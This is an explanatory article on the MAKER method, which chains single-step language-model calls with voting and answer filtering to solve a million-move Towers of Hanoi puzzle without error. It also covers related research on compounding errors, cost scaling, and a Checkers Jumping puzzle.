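# MAKER: how a language-model system completed a million-step task without an error

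## What problem does MAKER address, and how does it work?

MAKER is a method for getting large language models through very long tasks without a mistake. A large language model is a program, trained on a vast body of text, that continues the text it receives one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), at Cognizant AI Lab and the University of Texas at Austin, presented the method in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*. They used it to solve a version of the Towers of Hanoi puzzle that takes 1,048,575 moves, without a wrong move. MAKER splits a task into minimal steps and gives each step to a separate model call, a single request that takes in a text and returns one answer. It repeats the call until one answer has come back sufficiently more often than any other. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues call any system of this kind a massively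 decomposed agentic process (MDAP), and MAKER is their first.

### Why long tasks fail

Most tests of language models consist of separate questions, so a model that answers 99% of them correctly has a nearly perfect score. The same error rate is a bigger problem in a long chain of dependent steps, where one mistake can ruin the result. If each step has a 1% chance of going wrong, the first error comes on average at step 100. The chance of completing 100 steps without an error is 0.99^100, or about 37%, and for 1,000 steps it is about 1 in 23,000. To have even odds of completing 1,048,575 steps without an error, a model would need an error rate of at most about one in 1.5 million.

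Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that, by the same arithmetic, an improvement that hardly shows on a test of single questions can make the feasible task ten times longer. A model that gets 99% of steps right has even odds of completing 69 steps without an error, while one that gets 99.9% right has even odds of completing 693. Both calculations assume that the error rate stays the same throughout the task, which turns out to be too optimistic.

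### Towers of Hanoi and the dispute over it

Towers of Hanoi has three pegs and D disks of different sizes, all stacked on the first peg with the largest at the bottom. The player has to move the whole stack to the third peg. Each move shifts a single disk from the top of one peg to another peg, and no disk may rest on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2^D − 1 moves. Each added disk doubles the number of moves and adds one, because the smaller disks must all move to the spare peg, then the largest moves, then the smaller ones move back on top of it. Three disks need 7 moves, ten need 1,023 and twenty need 1,048,575. The puzzle is convenient for testing language models because the task can be made much longer without changing the rule for each move, and a short program can find the exact move at which an answer goes wrong.

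In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) made the Tower of Hanoi a test case in the argument over whether language models reason. They tested reasoning models (language models trained to write out long working before they answer) on it and three other puzzles, with 25 attempts per model at each size and a limit of 64,000 tokens. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved five disks almost every time. The models began to fail at seven or eight disks, and they solved none of the slightly larger puzzles. As they neared the point of collapse, they wrote less working, even though they had plenty of tokens left. They failed at about the same size even when the prompt included the solution algorithm.

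Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, replied that the test had measured how well models write out long lists of moves. Lawsen asked four models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for a program that prints the solution for 15 disks. They wrote correct programs with very high accuracy, in under 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran too few trials for firm statistics. Lawsen's other argument, that limits on answer length caused the failures, is weaker. At about 10 tokens a move, 64,000 tokens are enough for about 12 disks, and Lawsen concedes in a revised version that accuracy collapses well before that. The revised version instead relies on evidence that models sometimes stop partway through a list of moves and write that the pattern continues.

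Shojaee and colleagues answered in a later version of their paper. With eight disks, they note, the first wrong move comes at around move 40 of 255. A list that merely stops short contains no wrong move, so truncation cannot explain failures of this kind. They also tested whether chance was to blame. A language model normally picks each token partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much; at temperature zero it takes the likeliest token. DeepSeek-R1 at temperature zero still collapsed at eight disks. (Lawsen's other objection, that some of their River Crossing puzzles had no solution, led them to drop the larger sizes of that puzzle. It does not touch Hanoi.)

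Both sides can be right, because a model can write down the method and still make mistakes when carrying it out move by move. The mistakes also seem to become more frequent on bigger puzzles. A first error near move 40 suggests about one wrong move in 40. At that rate, a model would complete the 31 moves of the five-disk puzzle less than half the time, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet nearly always completed them. The same model made more than 100 correct moves with ten disks and fewer than 50 with twelve.

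Sinha and colleagues looked for the cause with a simple task. They separate planning (deciding what steps to take and in what order) from execution (carrying them out), and they supplied the plan. The model receives a dictionary that pairs common five-letter words with whole numbers. On each turn, it is given one word and has to add that word's number to a running total. All but the smallest models got the first turn right almost every time. Yet within 15 turns, the best model in this experiment, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of having made no errors.

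The researchers then changed the context, which is the text a model uses to write its next token (the prompt, the earlier turns, and its own answer so far). When they corrected every earlier answer, the largest models were still nearly perfect at turn 100. When they inserted wrong answers, accuracy fell, and it fell further the more they inserted. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. They attribute it to training, which teaches a model to produce the most likely continuation of its context. When the context is full of mistakes, they argue, that continuation is another mistake. Larger models were no less prone to self-conditioning. Reasoning models didn't show it, and they could also do many more additions in a single answer. GPT-5 managed 2,176, while Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432. For a model that didn't write out long working, removing old turns from the context helped considerably.

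All of these results concern models from 2025. Newer models start from a higher level, but their errors still compound:

- On Hanoi itself, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, ran nine puzzles on a set of models that included Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 Pro, and again report abrupt drops in accuracy past a certain size.
- *Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?* (2026) follows models through command-line tasks that come in segments. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 88% of the segments it reached and completed all six in 47% of runs; for GLM-5.3-Flash the figures were 74% and 16%. Raising 0.88 and 0.74 to the sixth power gives almost exactly those results.
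- *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) finds the error rate climbing within a run, with per-step accuracy at 0.58 in the first third and 0.44 in the last.

Another result suggests that the drop in performance on longer tasks depends on more than the model. In *ExeWorldBench* (2026), where models write code for simulated 3D worlds, GPT-6 Astra's score at 13 steps was about a fifth of its score on short tasks. Its score fell far less when it ran inside Codex, OpenAI's coding tool.

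### What MAKER does at each step

MAKER changes how the model is given work without changing the model itself. The name stands for its three components: Maximal Agentic decomposition, first-to-ahead-by-K Error correction, and Red-flagging.

Decomposition comes first. In Hanoi a step is one move of one disk, and every step gets its own call. Meyerson and colleagues call such a call a microagent, since it has one tiny job and only the information that the job requires. The prompt, which they adapted from the one Shojaee and colleagues used, contains the rules, a solved example with three disks, and instructions on the format of the answer. It also states the strategy:

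- If the previous move did not move disk 1 (the smallest), move disk 1 one peg clockwise, from peg 0 to 1, from 1 to 2, or from 2 back to 0.
- If the previous move did move disk 1, make the only legal move that leaves disk 1 alone.

This procedure solves the puzzle for any even number of disks. A player following it needs to know only the previous move and the current position of the disks, so those two items complete the prompt. Leaving out the thousands of earlier moves prevents self-conditioning and keeps the context from growing between the first step and the last.

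Independent evidence indicates that this isolation helps. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) gave o4-mini, GPT-5.2 and two open models the strategy for Hanoi and a checkers puzzle. They compared one long answer, a series of restarts from the current position, and one call per step. One call per step generally did best, although GPT-5.2 did better with restarts on larger puzzles.

The call returns some written working, then the next move and the position after that move. The move is given as three numbers: the disk, the peg it leaves and the peg it goes to. Asking for the position adds another chance of error, but the next call needs it.

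Step 950,202 of the full run shows how this goes. The previous move took disk 2 from peg 2 to peg 1. The position, with each peg listed from bottom to top, was:

- peg 0: 6, 5, 4, 1
- peg 1: 17, 16, 7, 2
- peg 2: 20, 19, 18, 15, 14, 13, 12, 11, 10, 9, 8, 3

Disk 1 did not move in the previous step, so the first rule applies. In its answer, the model identifies disk 1 on top of peg 0 and peg 1 as the next peg clockwise. It gives the move as [1, 0, 1], meaning that disk 1 moves from peg 0 to peg 1, and then writes out the new position, with 6, 5, 4 on peg 0 and 17, 16, 7, 2, 1 on peg 1. The whole answer took 256 tokens. At step 950,203, the second rule applies because disk 1 has just moved. The top disks are now 4, 1 and 3, and the only legal move without disk 1 puts disk 3 on disk 4.

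MAKER decides each step by vote. It calls the model repeatedly with the same prompt and treats each distinct combination of move and position as a candidate. The first candidate to lead every other by k votes wins. In the full run k was 3, so three identical answers settled a step at once. If the first three votes split two to one, the leader needed two more in a row to win four to one. MAKER therefore makes more calls on steps where the answers disagree. The k needed depends on the length of the task and the model's error rate. The answers can differ only if sampling involves some randomness, and Meyerson and colleagues took the first vote on each step at temperature 0 and the rest at 0.1.

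MAKER relies on voting, but Sinha and colleagues found that voting barely helped in their running-total task. They tested a fairly small model, Gemma3 12B, which answered mid-conversation without writing out its working. In MAKER, the model writes out its working and starts each call from a clean prompt. This may explain the different results, though neither paper tests it directly.

MAKER checks each answer before counting it as a vote, a step called red-flagging. It discards any answer that runs past 750 tokens or departs from the required format, and calls the model again. Developers more often write code to repair badly formatted answers. Meyerson and colleagues did this in their early tests, but stopped because bad format and excessive length tended to go together with bad reasoning. At step 539,011, for example, the top disks were 8, 1 and 3, disk 1 had just moved, and the right move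 was disk 3 onto disk 8. One answer treated disk 2, which lay underneath disk 1, as free to move. It therefore found three legal moves where the strategy should leave exactly one, and kept returning to the contradiction until it hit a limit of 2,048 tokens while writing out a position.

The check covers only the answer's format. The move must be three whole numbers, and the position must be three lists that together contain each disk from 1 to 20 exactly once. The check does not test whether the move is legal, so an answer that put disk 8 on top of disk 3 could pass, and only the voting could then reject it.

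Once a candidate wins, MAKER adds its move to the solution and puts the move and the new position into the next prompt. It does not pass on the model's reasoning or the losing answers. MAKER never goes back to an earlier step, so if a wrong position wins the vote, every later call builds on it.

### When voting works

Voting amplifies whatever answer the model is most likely to give. MAKER therefore requires steps small enough that, at every step, a correct answer is likely to come up and no wrong answer is likelier. Where a wrong answer is likelier, extra votes make the error more certain. High average accuracy across steps is not enough, because one bad step in a million can make the whole task fail.

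Hanoi appears to meet the condition comfortably. When Pushkin and Abbé sampled o4-mini's answers on every step of puzzles with up to 12 disks, no step had an error rate above about 8%. It helps that each step has exactly one right answer under the strategy, and that the next step depends only on the position of the disks and the last move. A task in which step 5,000 depended on a detail from step 12 would need a longer prompt or a summary that included that detail.

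Meyerson and colleagues distinguish insight (coming up with ideas, plans and strategies) from execution (following them through). Their Hanoi system does only execution, since people supplied the strategy and defined the steps. They concede that ordinary code can also solve the puzzle, but they chose it to find out how many model calls can follow one another without an error. Steps that require insight would be harder for MAKER to handle, because it counts two answers as the same vote only if they are identical, and two good plans for the same problem seldom match.

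## How do the chance of success and the cost change as the task gets longer?

In Meyerson and colleagues' theory, the chance that MAKER completes a task without an error depends on the number of steps s, the chance p that a single vote is right, and the lead k that an answer needs to win. With k fixed, the chance of success falls exponentially as the task gets longer. But raising k by one can make the feasible task hundreds of times longer, and it adds about one call per step. The cost of a reliable run therefore grows only a little faster than the length of the task.

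### The chance of a perfect run

Meyerson and colleagues start with a single step and assume that each vote goes to the right answer with probability p or to a single wrong answer with probability 1 − p. This is the worst case, because if the wrong votes are split among several answers, each of them is easier to beat. The vote is then a form of gambler's ruin, a problem in probability theory. *Generalized Gambler's Ruin Problem* (2016) describes the classical game, in which two players bet a dollar at a time on tosses of a coin, possibly a biased one, until one of them is bankrupt. MAKER's vote corresponds to a game in which both players start with k dollars.

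The chance that the right answer wins follows from a short argument. Take any sequence of votes that ends with the right answer ahead by k, such as right, wrong, right, right for k = 2. Swapping every vote gives a sequence in which the wrong answer wins by k. The original has k more right votes than wrong ones and the swapped version has k more wrong votes than right ones, so the original is (p/(1 − p))^k times as likely. Since this holds for every such pair, the odds of a right decision are (p/(1 − p))^k to 1. As a probability, that is

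1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k).

If p is above one half, a large enough k brings the chance that a single decision is right as close to 1 as needed. For a task of s steps, the chance that every decision is right is that single-decision chance raised to the power s.

GPT-4.1 mini, the OpenAI model that Meyerson and colleagues used for the full run, got 0.22% of steps wrong in their calibration. A right vote was thus about 454 times as likely as a wrong one. Over the 1,048,575 steps of the 20-disk puzzle, the formula gives:

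| Lead needed (k) | Wrong decisions | Chance of a perfect run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 455 | e^−2309 (effectively zero) |
| 2 | 1 in 206,000 | 0.6% |
| 3 | 1 in 93 million | 98.9% |
| 4 | 1 in 42 billion | 99.998% |

Solving for k gives the smallest lead that reaches a target probability t, which is ln(t^(−1/s) − 1) / ln((1 − p)/p), rounded up. For long tasks, t^(−1/s) − 1 is approximately −ln(t)/s, so k grows as the logarithm of s. Each additional vote of lead multiplies the feasible task length by p/(1 − p). For GPT-4.1 mini and a 95% chance of success, k = 3 is enough for about 4.8 million steps and k = 4 for about 2.2 billion. For a model that gets one step in ten wrong, each additional vote multiplies the feasible length by only 9.

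Meyerson and colleagues chose this voting rule because of its link to the sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s for deciding between two hypotheses with as few observations as possible. The test tracks how much more likely the data are under one hypothesis than under the other, and stops once that ratio reaches a set bound. Here the two hypotheses are that one answer is right and that the other is. Each vote multiplies or divides the ratio by p/(1 − p), so the ratio depends only on the lead, and stopping at a bound means stopping at a lead of k. No procedure with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average. For example, a simple majority among five calls would use five calls on every step and, at GPT-4.1 mini's error rate, pick the wrong answer about ten times as often as MAKER's rule with k = 3, giving an 89% chance of a perfect run.

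### The expected cost

With each vote, the right answer's lead changes by +1 with probability p and by −1 with probability 1 − p, so it grows by 2p − 1 on average. Reaching a lead of k therefore takes about k/(2p − 1) votes. If one call costs c, the whole task costs about

c · s · k / (2p − 1).

With GPT-4.1 mini and k = 3, the task takes 3.01 votes per step and about 3.16 million calls in all. Because k grows as ln s, where s is the number of steps, the total number of calls grows as s ln s. In practice this is close to proportional to s, since going from a million steps to a billion raises the number of votes per step only from three to four. The votes on each step can run in parallel, and the running time then grows only in proportion to s.

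If a fraction v of answers passes the red-flag check, each vote takes 1/v calls on average, and the cost becomes c · s · k / (v(2p − 1)), where p is now the chance that a passing answer is right. A stricter check lowers v but may raise p. Discarding 5% of answers raises the cost by about 5%, while a rise in p that lets k drop from 4 to 3 cuts it by about a quarter.

Pushkin and Abbé measured token counts that agree well with the cost formula. They ran o4-mini and GPT-5.2 on their checkers puzzle, first with one call per step and then with first-to-ahead-by-3 voting. Voting used 3.0 to 3.5 times as many tokens, and the formula gives a little over 3 times for an accurate model.

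Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, prove that on some tasks no method can do better than s ln s if it only resamples each step and never learns whether an answer was right. With a perfect checker, the system can retry each step until the checker accepts an answer, which takes 1/p calls per step on average, however long the task is. For GPT-4.1 mini that would be 1.002 calls per step, plus the checks. An imperfect checker is much less useful on its own. If it let through 1% of wrong answers, a million-step run would still contain about 23 errors.

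### Which model is cheapest?

To estimate p, Meyerson and colleagues tested models on randomly chosen steps of the puzzle. This is easy for Hanoi because a program can supply the position before any step and the correct move, so the calls can run in parallel. For most tasks, the correct answers aren't available in advance. They did not use red-flagging in these tests, and they allowed answers of up to 2,048 tokens. The error rates stayed roughly constant as they added disks, which is important because the formulas hold p fixed while the task grows.

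They then projected what a 95% chance of solving the 20-disk puzzle would cost with each of nine models, one of them at two temperatures. The models and prices are those of October 2025:

| Model | Price per million output tokens | Tokens per answer | Error rate | k | Projected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20B | $0.20 | 1,104 | 0.0358 | 6 | $1,700 |
| GPT-4.1 mini (temperature 0.1) | $1.60 | 538 | 0.0022 | 3 | $3,500 |
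| GPT-4.1 mini (temperature 1) | $1.60 | 580 | 0.0040 | 4 | $4,900 |
| o3-mini (low effort) | $4.40 | 535 | 0.0018 | 3 | $9,400 |
| Qwen3 235B | $0.60 | 449 | 0.2342 | 15 | $11,500 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | $1.70 | 1,004 | 0.0569 | 6 | $14,600 |
| Kimi K2 | $3.00 | 925 | 0.0393 | 6 | $22,900 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | $0.40 | 842 | 0.3571 | 29 | $41,900 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | $5.00 | 588 | 0.1839 | 12 | $71,200 |
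| Llama 3.2 3B | $0.06 | 434 | 1.0 | none | none |

Voting can make up for a fairly high error rate if the calls are cheap. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20B made 16 times as many errors as GPT-4.1 mini, but its tokens cost an eighth as much, and its projected total cost is half as much. Meyerson and colleagues still used GPT-4.1 mini for the full run because OpenAI's service was more reliable than together.ai, which hosted the open models. The advantage of cheap calls disappears as p approaches one half, because each step needs many more votes. Claude Haiku 4.5 would need about 19 votes per step and GPT-4.1 nano about 101. Voting would not help Llama 3.2 3B, which got every step wrong.

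Better accuracy saves money only if it lowers k. OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini made slightly fewer errors than GPT-4.1 mini but needed the same k, and it would have cost nearly three times as much. A model would need an error rate of about 1 in 4,500 for k = 2 to be enough.

It is safer to compare models by the full formula than to pick the one with the lowest c/p, a shortcut that Meyerson and colleagues suggest, because c/p doesn't account for how quickly the number of votes rises as p falls towards one half. In the table, GPT-4.1 nano has a lower c/p than GPT-4.1 mini, but its projected cost is 12 times as high.

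### How many steps should each call get?

Meyerson and colleagues argue for dividing a task as finely as possible. If each call has to return m steps instead of one, it gets them all right with probability p^m, so collecting enough matching answers takes more calls. With k fixed, their formula gives a cost p^−(m−1) times that of single steps, which grows exponentially with m.

The cost grows slowly at first as m, the number of steps per call, increases. At GPT-4.1 mini's error rate, ten steps per call cost 2% more than one, and a hundred cost 24% more. At a thousand, the task costs nine times as much. The cost rises much sooner for a less accurate model. With gpt-oss-20B, ten steps per call add 39%, and a hundred make the task 37 times as expensive. As a rough rule, the extra cost stays small while m is well below 1/(1 − p), which is about 450 steps for GPT-4.1 mini and 28 for gpt-oss-20B.

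A hundred steps per call costs 24% more than one, although the formulas, taken literally, make it 17% cheaper. They give the lower figure because only 10,486 decisions have to be right, so k = 2 just reaches the 95% target. But they assume that only one wrong answer is possible at each decision, which Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge is favourable to large m. A hundred-step answer can go wrong at any of a hundred places, and each mistake produces a different wrong answer that could win the vote. Counting them all makes a wrong decision about a hundred times as likely, which cancels the benefit of having a hundredth as many decisions. So k has to stay at 3, which gives the 24% increase.

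A stronger reason for longer answers is that the prompt costs the same whether the call returns one step or fifty. The formula omits this because it treats the cost of a call as proportional to m. Output tokens account for about $2,700 of GPT-4.1 mini's projected $3,500, and prompts account for the rest. Zhao and colleagues derive the best interval between checks for a system that returns to the last checkpoint after an error. To find it, they divide the cost of a check, measured in steps, by the error rate, and the interval is roughly the square root of the result. The same calculation applies to MAKER with the prompt in place of the check. GPT-4.1 mini's prompt costs about 0.29 times as much as its output for one step, so the cheapest choice would be about 11 steps per call, which would save just under a fifth of the cost.

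Zhao and colleagues tested their version with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 16-step chains of arithmetic, where the model got 4.9% of steps wrong. They counted each check as 1, 4 or 16 calls. As they had predicted, the total number of calls was lowest when they checked every 4, 8 and 16 steps, respectively.

However, models lose accuracy as context grows, so p may fall when m rises. *Lost in Context* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 3.7, solving Hanoi in a single answer, succeeded on 98% of five-disk puzzles and 41% of eight-disk ones. If errors are independent, its error rate per move rose from about 0.07% over 31 moves to 0.35% over 255, but its 8% success rate with ten disks implies a lower error rate of about 0.25%. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026), which asked models for the opening moves of a ten-disk puzzle with shuffled labels, likewise attributes the collapse in accuracy on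 long answers to an accumulation of small random errors.

The loss can be far greater when each step depends on what came before. In *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, Anchan and Sen (2026) had gpt-oss-20B keep the running balance of a ledger in which some transactions referred back to earlier ones. Its error rate per step rose from 2.7% with less than 2,000 tokens of context to 71% with more than 36,000. In a separate pilot, they put up to 63,000 tokens of irrelevant text in front of arithmetic problems. The share of wrong results stayed between 3.5% and 6%, although at 63,000 tokens the model left out the required answer line a quarter of the time.

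Anchan and Sen balance this loss against the information lost when one agent hands over to the next. In the simplest version of their model, the best number of steps per agent is √(2h/g), where h is the loss at each handover and g is how much the text of each further step raises the failure rate. For the ledger, this was 4.8 steps. When each agent handled five transactions and then wrote a note for the next, the agents got the final balance right on 64% of 20-step ledgers, compared with 49% for a single agent. On 100-step ledgers, they got it right 10% of the time, and a single agent never did. Anchan and Sen did not test agents that handled one transaction each.

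A handover in Hanoi loses no information, so h is zero and the best number of steps between handovers in Anchan and Sen's model is one. When a summary does lose information, voting can't restore it. If each handover had a one-in-a-million chance of losing information the next step needed, that alone would cut the chance of completing the 20-disk puzzle to about 35%.

More capable models can also do more per call. Zhao and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra chains of 16 maths problems, in which each problem used the previous answer. When it worked through a whole chain in a single call, it got the final answer right on 65 of 70 chains. With one problem per call and a check of each answer, it got all 70 right, but used about two and a half times as many input tokens. The check may account for some of the improvement in accuracy. Pushkin and Abbé suggest that GPT-5.2 did better on larger puzzles with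 several steps per call because it could start from an easy position and continue correctly through steps that it got wrong when given them alone.

These results are stronger evidence for short calls than for the shortest possible ones. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) treats the best size as an open question and warns that dividing a task very finely adds the overhead of repeatedly summarising the state.

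### What the formulas assume

These calculations all assume that errors are independent, meaning that a wrong answer to a step doesn't make the same wrong answer more likely on the next try. Meyerson and colleagues checked this by running GPT-4.1 mini twice on the same 10,000 steps, and no step went wrong both times. This is consistent with independence, since two runs with about 22 independent errors each would share an error only about once in 20 such comparisons. But 10,000 steps are less than 1% of the full puzzle, so the test could easily have missed a few steps that the model repeatedly gets wrong.

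The formulas also use the same p for every step, so they can greatly underestimate errors when some steps are much harder than others. Suppose GPT-4.1 mini's average error rate of 0.22% came from error rates of 20% on one step in a hundred and 0.02% on the rest. With k = 3, about 160 decisions would be wrong in a million-step run, but the formula predicts 0.01. Zhao and colleagues found this kind of variation in GPT-6 Astra on simple arithmetic, where error rates differed sharply from one point in the chain to another.

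Finally, the formulas assume that matching answers are easy to recognise, as they are in Hanoi. But an agent that uses websites can word the same action in many ways. *Agentic Test-Time Scaling for WebAgents* (2026) found that choosing each action by majority vote among 20 candidates, instead of taking a single one, lowered the success rate on the Online-Mind2Web benchmark from 22.6% to 15.1%. This is probably because different wordings of the same action split the vote. Meyerson and colleagues propose using a language model to judge whether two answers mean the same thing. The formulas don't account for the extra calls this would require or for errors in the judgements.

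## What did the million-step run show, and does the method work on other tasks?

MAKER solved the 20-disk puzzle on its only full attempt, getting all 1,048,575 moves right. Meyerson and colleagues used GPT-4.1 mini, accepted an answer once it led by three votes, and discarded answers longer than 750 tokens. The run took more than 3.1 million votes, nearly all of which were the first three on each step. The same votes also solve the puzzle under a weaker rule, in which the first answer to get three votes wins, regardless of its lead.

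### One run and three million votes

The published algorithm settles each step before starting the next. The run probably went in rounds instead, with a vote on every step in each round. Meyerson and colleagues don't say so outright, but they count the steps still undecided after each round, and they raised the length limit to 2,048 tokens for the first two rounds to study long answers. Rounds are possible because a program can supply the position before any step, as in the calibration tests.

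The order of the steps did not affect the result, because every winning answer contained the right next position, and a sequential run with the same votes would have produced the same prompts. In a task where nobody knows the positions beforehand, a run would take much longer because each step has to wait for the one before it. At five seconds a step, a million steps take about two months.

One success is weak evidence of how often MAKER would succeed. A system that solved the puzzle in 5% of attempts would have a 5% chance of solving it on its first attempt, so at the usual 95% confidence the run rules out only success rates below 5%. A 5% chance of a perfect run corresponds to an error rate of about one decision in 350,000.

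The votes are much more informative, because they show how close the decisions came to going wrong. About one in 1,000 answers of normal length was wrong. If errors at that rate were independent, about 3,000 steps would still be undecided after three votes, about ten after five, and almost certainly none after seven. The number of undecided steps fell steeply from round to round, as the theory predicts. But a few steps needed far more votes than independent errors would predict, including step 10,241, which took 18.

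At that step disk 1 had just moved, and the position, from bottom to top, was:

- peg 0: 20, 19, 18, 17, 16, 15, 12, 1
- peg 1: 13
- peg 2: 14, 11, 10, 9, 8, 7, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2

The right move puts disk 2 on disk 13. In many of its answers, GPT-4.1 mini treated disk 14, at the bottom of peg 2, as the top disk and moved disk 13 onto that peg. Some of these answers listed disk 13 at the bottom of peg 2, and others listed it at the top. Since a candidate includes the resulting position of the disks as well as the move, answers with the same wrong move were split between two candidates.

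That split may have saved the run. With three candidates and a final lead of three, the right answer must have had between 8 and 10 of the 18 votes. If MAKER had compared moves alone, the right move would have been at most two votes ahead at that point, and possibly behind. Meyerson and colleagues drew extra votes afterwards, and the right answer's lead kept growing, so the model does give it more often than either wrong answer. But suppose the model gets this step right half the time and divides its errors equally between the two wrong answers. The right answer would then lose the vote between a ninth and a fifth of the time. This one step would lower the chance of a perfect run to between 80% and 89%, while the formula, using the average error rate, gives 98.9%.

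### Does red-flagging help?

In the first two rounds, error rates rose sharply to around 10% once an answer passed about 700 tokens. But answers that long were so rare that discarding them hardly changed the average error rate, and the required lead stayed at three.

Red-flagging had a larger effect on repeated errors. Meyerson and colleagues counted the steps on which the first two votes were both wrong. Independent errors would produce at most one or two such steps in the whole puzzle. There were many more with the 2,048-token limit and a parser that repaired badly formatted answers. A shorter limit and a parser that rejected those answers prevented some of these double errors.

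This is good evidence that confused answers tend to recur on the same steps. It doesn't show that the run would have failed without the check, since Meyerson and colleagues didn't repeat the run without it. The check also didn't help on step 10,241, where both wrong answers listed every disk exactly once. A test for illegal moves would have rejected both answers, because they put disk 13 on a peg whose top disk was 2.

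### The supplied strategy

One objection is that a short program can solve the puzzle. Meyerson and colleagues reply that they were measuring how far model calls can be chained. They add that although the prompt supplied the strategy, it is the one models most often propose when they aren't given one. Another objection is that real tasks usually tolerate a few mistakes. The researchers reply that some safety-critical systems do not, and that a test with no tolerance exposes rare kinds of error that a looser one would miss.

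The reply justifies using Hanoi to test execution. It gives less support to their claim that the run demonstrates a "multi-agent advantage", meaning a solution that no single agent could reach. A single model call can write a program that prints the moves, as Lawsen showed for 15 disks, so the claim holds only for agents that may not use code. Cognizant's *Shattering the Illusion* (2025), the laboratory's own announcement, repeats the claim but also describes MAKER as executing a known plan. It names planning and generating ideas as the next things to decompose.

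Meyerson and colleagues ran a small first test on multiplication, which language models do badly when the numbers are long. They gave GPT-4.1 mini pairs of five-digit or six-digit numbers and let it decide how to divide the work. One agent proposes how to split a problem into two simpler ones and how to combine the results. The system collects 2k − 1 such proposals, and other agents vote until one proposal has k votes. The system then splits each simpler problem in the same way, down to a fixed depth of five, where agents solve the remaining pieces directly. Agents also vote on the answers to the pieces and on how to combine them. Because agents choose among proposals, two good plans don't have to match word for word, which MAKER's original rule would require.

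Accuracy rose with k, reaching 100% on the five-digit problems and 95% on the six-digit ones, so voting can work on a decomposition that the model produces itself. But these problems break into dozens of pieces at most, and the six-digit ones still produced errors. Long multiplication is also a textbook procedure that appears many times in the model's training data, so the decomposition was easy to find.

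### Checkers Jumping

Pushkin and Abbé reported a harder test, Checkers Jumping, in March 2026. The puzzle is played on a row of 2n + 1 cells, with n red pieces on the left, n blue pieces on the right and an empty cell between them. Pieces move only forwards, either sliding into the empty cell or jumping into it over one piece of the other colour. The aim is to swap the two colours, which takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves. As in Hanoi, the prompt contained the strategy, and each call returned a move and the new position.

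Pushkin and Abbé compared single calls for each step, the same calls with MAKER's voting rule and a lead of three, and a method of their own called Lookahead-Enhanced Atomic Decomposition (LEAD). The percentages are the share of puzzles solved:

| Model | n | Moves | One call per step | With voting | LEAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 11 | 143 | 14% | 76% | 100% |
| o4-mini | 12 | 168 | 0% | 16% | 52% |
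| o4-mini | 13 | 195 | 0% | 0% | 80% |
| GPT-5.2 | 13 | 195 | 0% | 20% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 14 | 224 | 36% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 15 | 255 | 0% | 0% | 87% |
| GPT-5.2 | 16 | 288 | 4% | 96% | 100% |

(A later version of the paper gives 56% and 76% for o4-mini with LEAD at n = 12 and 13.)

The method thus failed every time on a 195-move puzzle, though it had completed a million moves of Hanoi with a weaker model. Length can't be the reason, because GPT-5.2 with voting nearly always solved the 288-move puzzle but never solved the 255-move one.

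The cause is a small number of hard steps. On most moves the error rate was close to zero, but from n = 12 o4-mini got some moves wrong more than half the time, and GPT-5.2 did much the same at n = 15. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a step 40% of the time and the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Voting with a lead of three reduces the chance of a right answer to 23%, and a lead of ten reduces it to 2%. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) states that, in general, as samples from one model accumulate, the accuracy of the vote approaches the share of questions for which the model's most common answer is right. In a chain of steps, a single step whose most common answer is wrong makes success almost impossible.

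The wrong answers here did coincide. Pushkin and Abbé sampled o4-mini 50 times on each of two difficult steps at n = 13. It gave the right answer 34 times on one and 33 on the other, and on each step the remaining samples all gave the same wrong answer. Every wrong answer had the right move but an error in copying the board, usually one red piece missing from a long row of identical ones. GPT-5.2 tended to add a blue piece. In Hanoi, each disk has its own number, which makes positions easier to copy, and most errors are wrong moves. Pushkin and Abbé suggest numbering the checkers too.

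They adopted MAKER's voting rule but did not test red-flagging. This is a large omission, since MAKER's parser rejects any Hanoi position that doesn't contain each disk exactly once. A similar check for Checkers Jumping would require n red pieces, n blue pieces and one empty cell, so it would reject every board of the wrong length. On the two steps just described, that would leave o4-mini with few if any wrong votes, and each vote would take about one and a half calls. The full MAKER method would therefore probably do much better on this puzzle than voting alone, though this is an inference. Such a check works only where someone can specify what a valid position looks like, and it can't catch a valid but incorrect position.

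To handle hard steps, LEAD first takes eight ordinary votes on a step and accepts the answer if all eight agree. If they don't, it asks the model to write out the next eight moves from the current position and from each of the two or three positions before it. Each sequence contains a prediction for the disputed step, which counts as a vote, and the first answer to lead by three votes wins.

On GPT-5.2's hardest step at n = 15, the model was right half the time when it started at that step, 74% of the time when it started one step earlier, and every time when it started two or three steps earlier. Something about that exact prompt seems to trigger the mistake, and starting earlier helps avoid it. Meyerson and colleagues make a related suggestion, to paraphrase the prompt between votes, but they did not test it.

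LEAD uses several times as many tokens as MAKER's voting, partly because it takes at least eight votes on every step, even easy ones. It also relies on disagreement among the votes to find the hard steps. If a model gave the same wrong answer 90% of the time, the first eight votes would all agree on that answer in 43% of cases, and LEAD would accept it without looking further.

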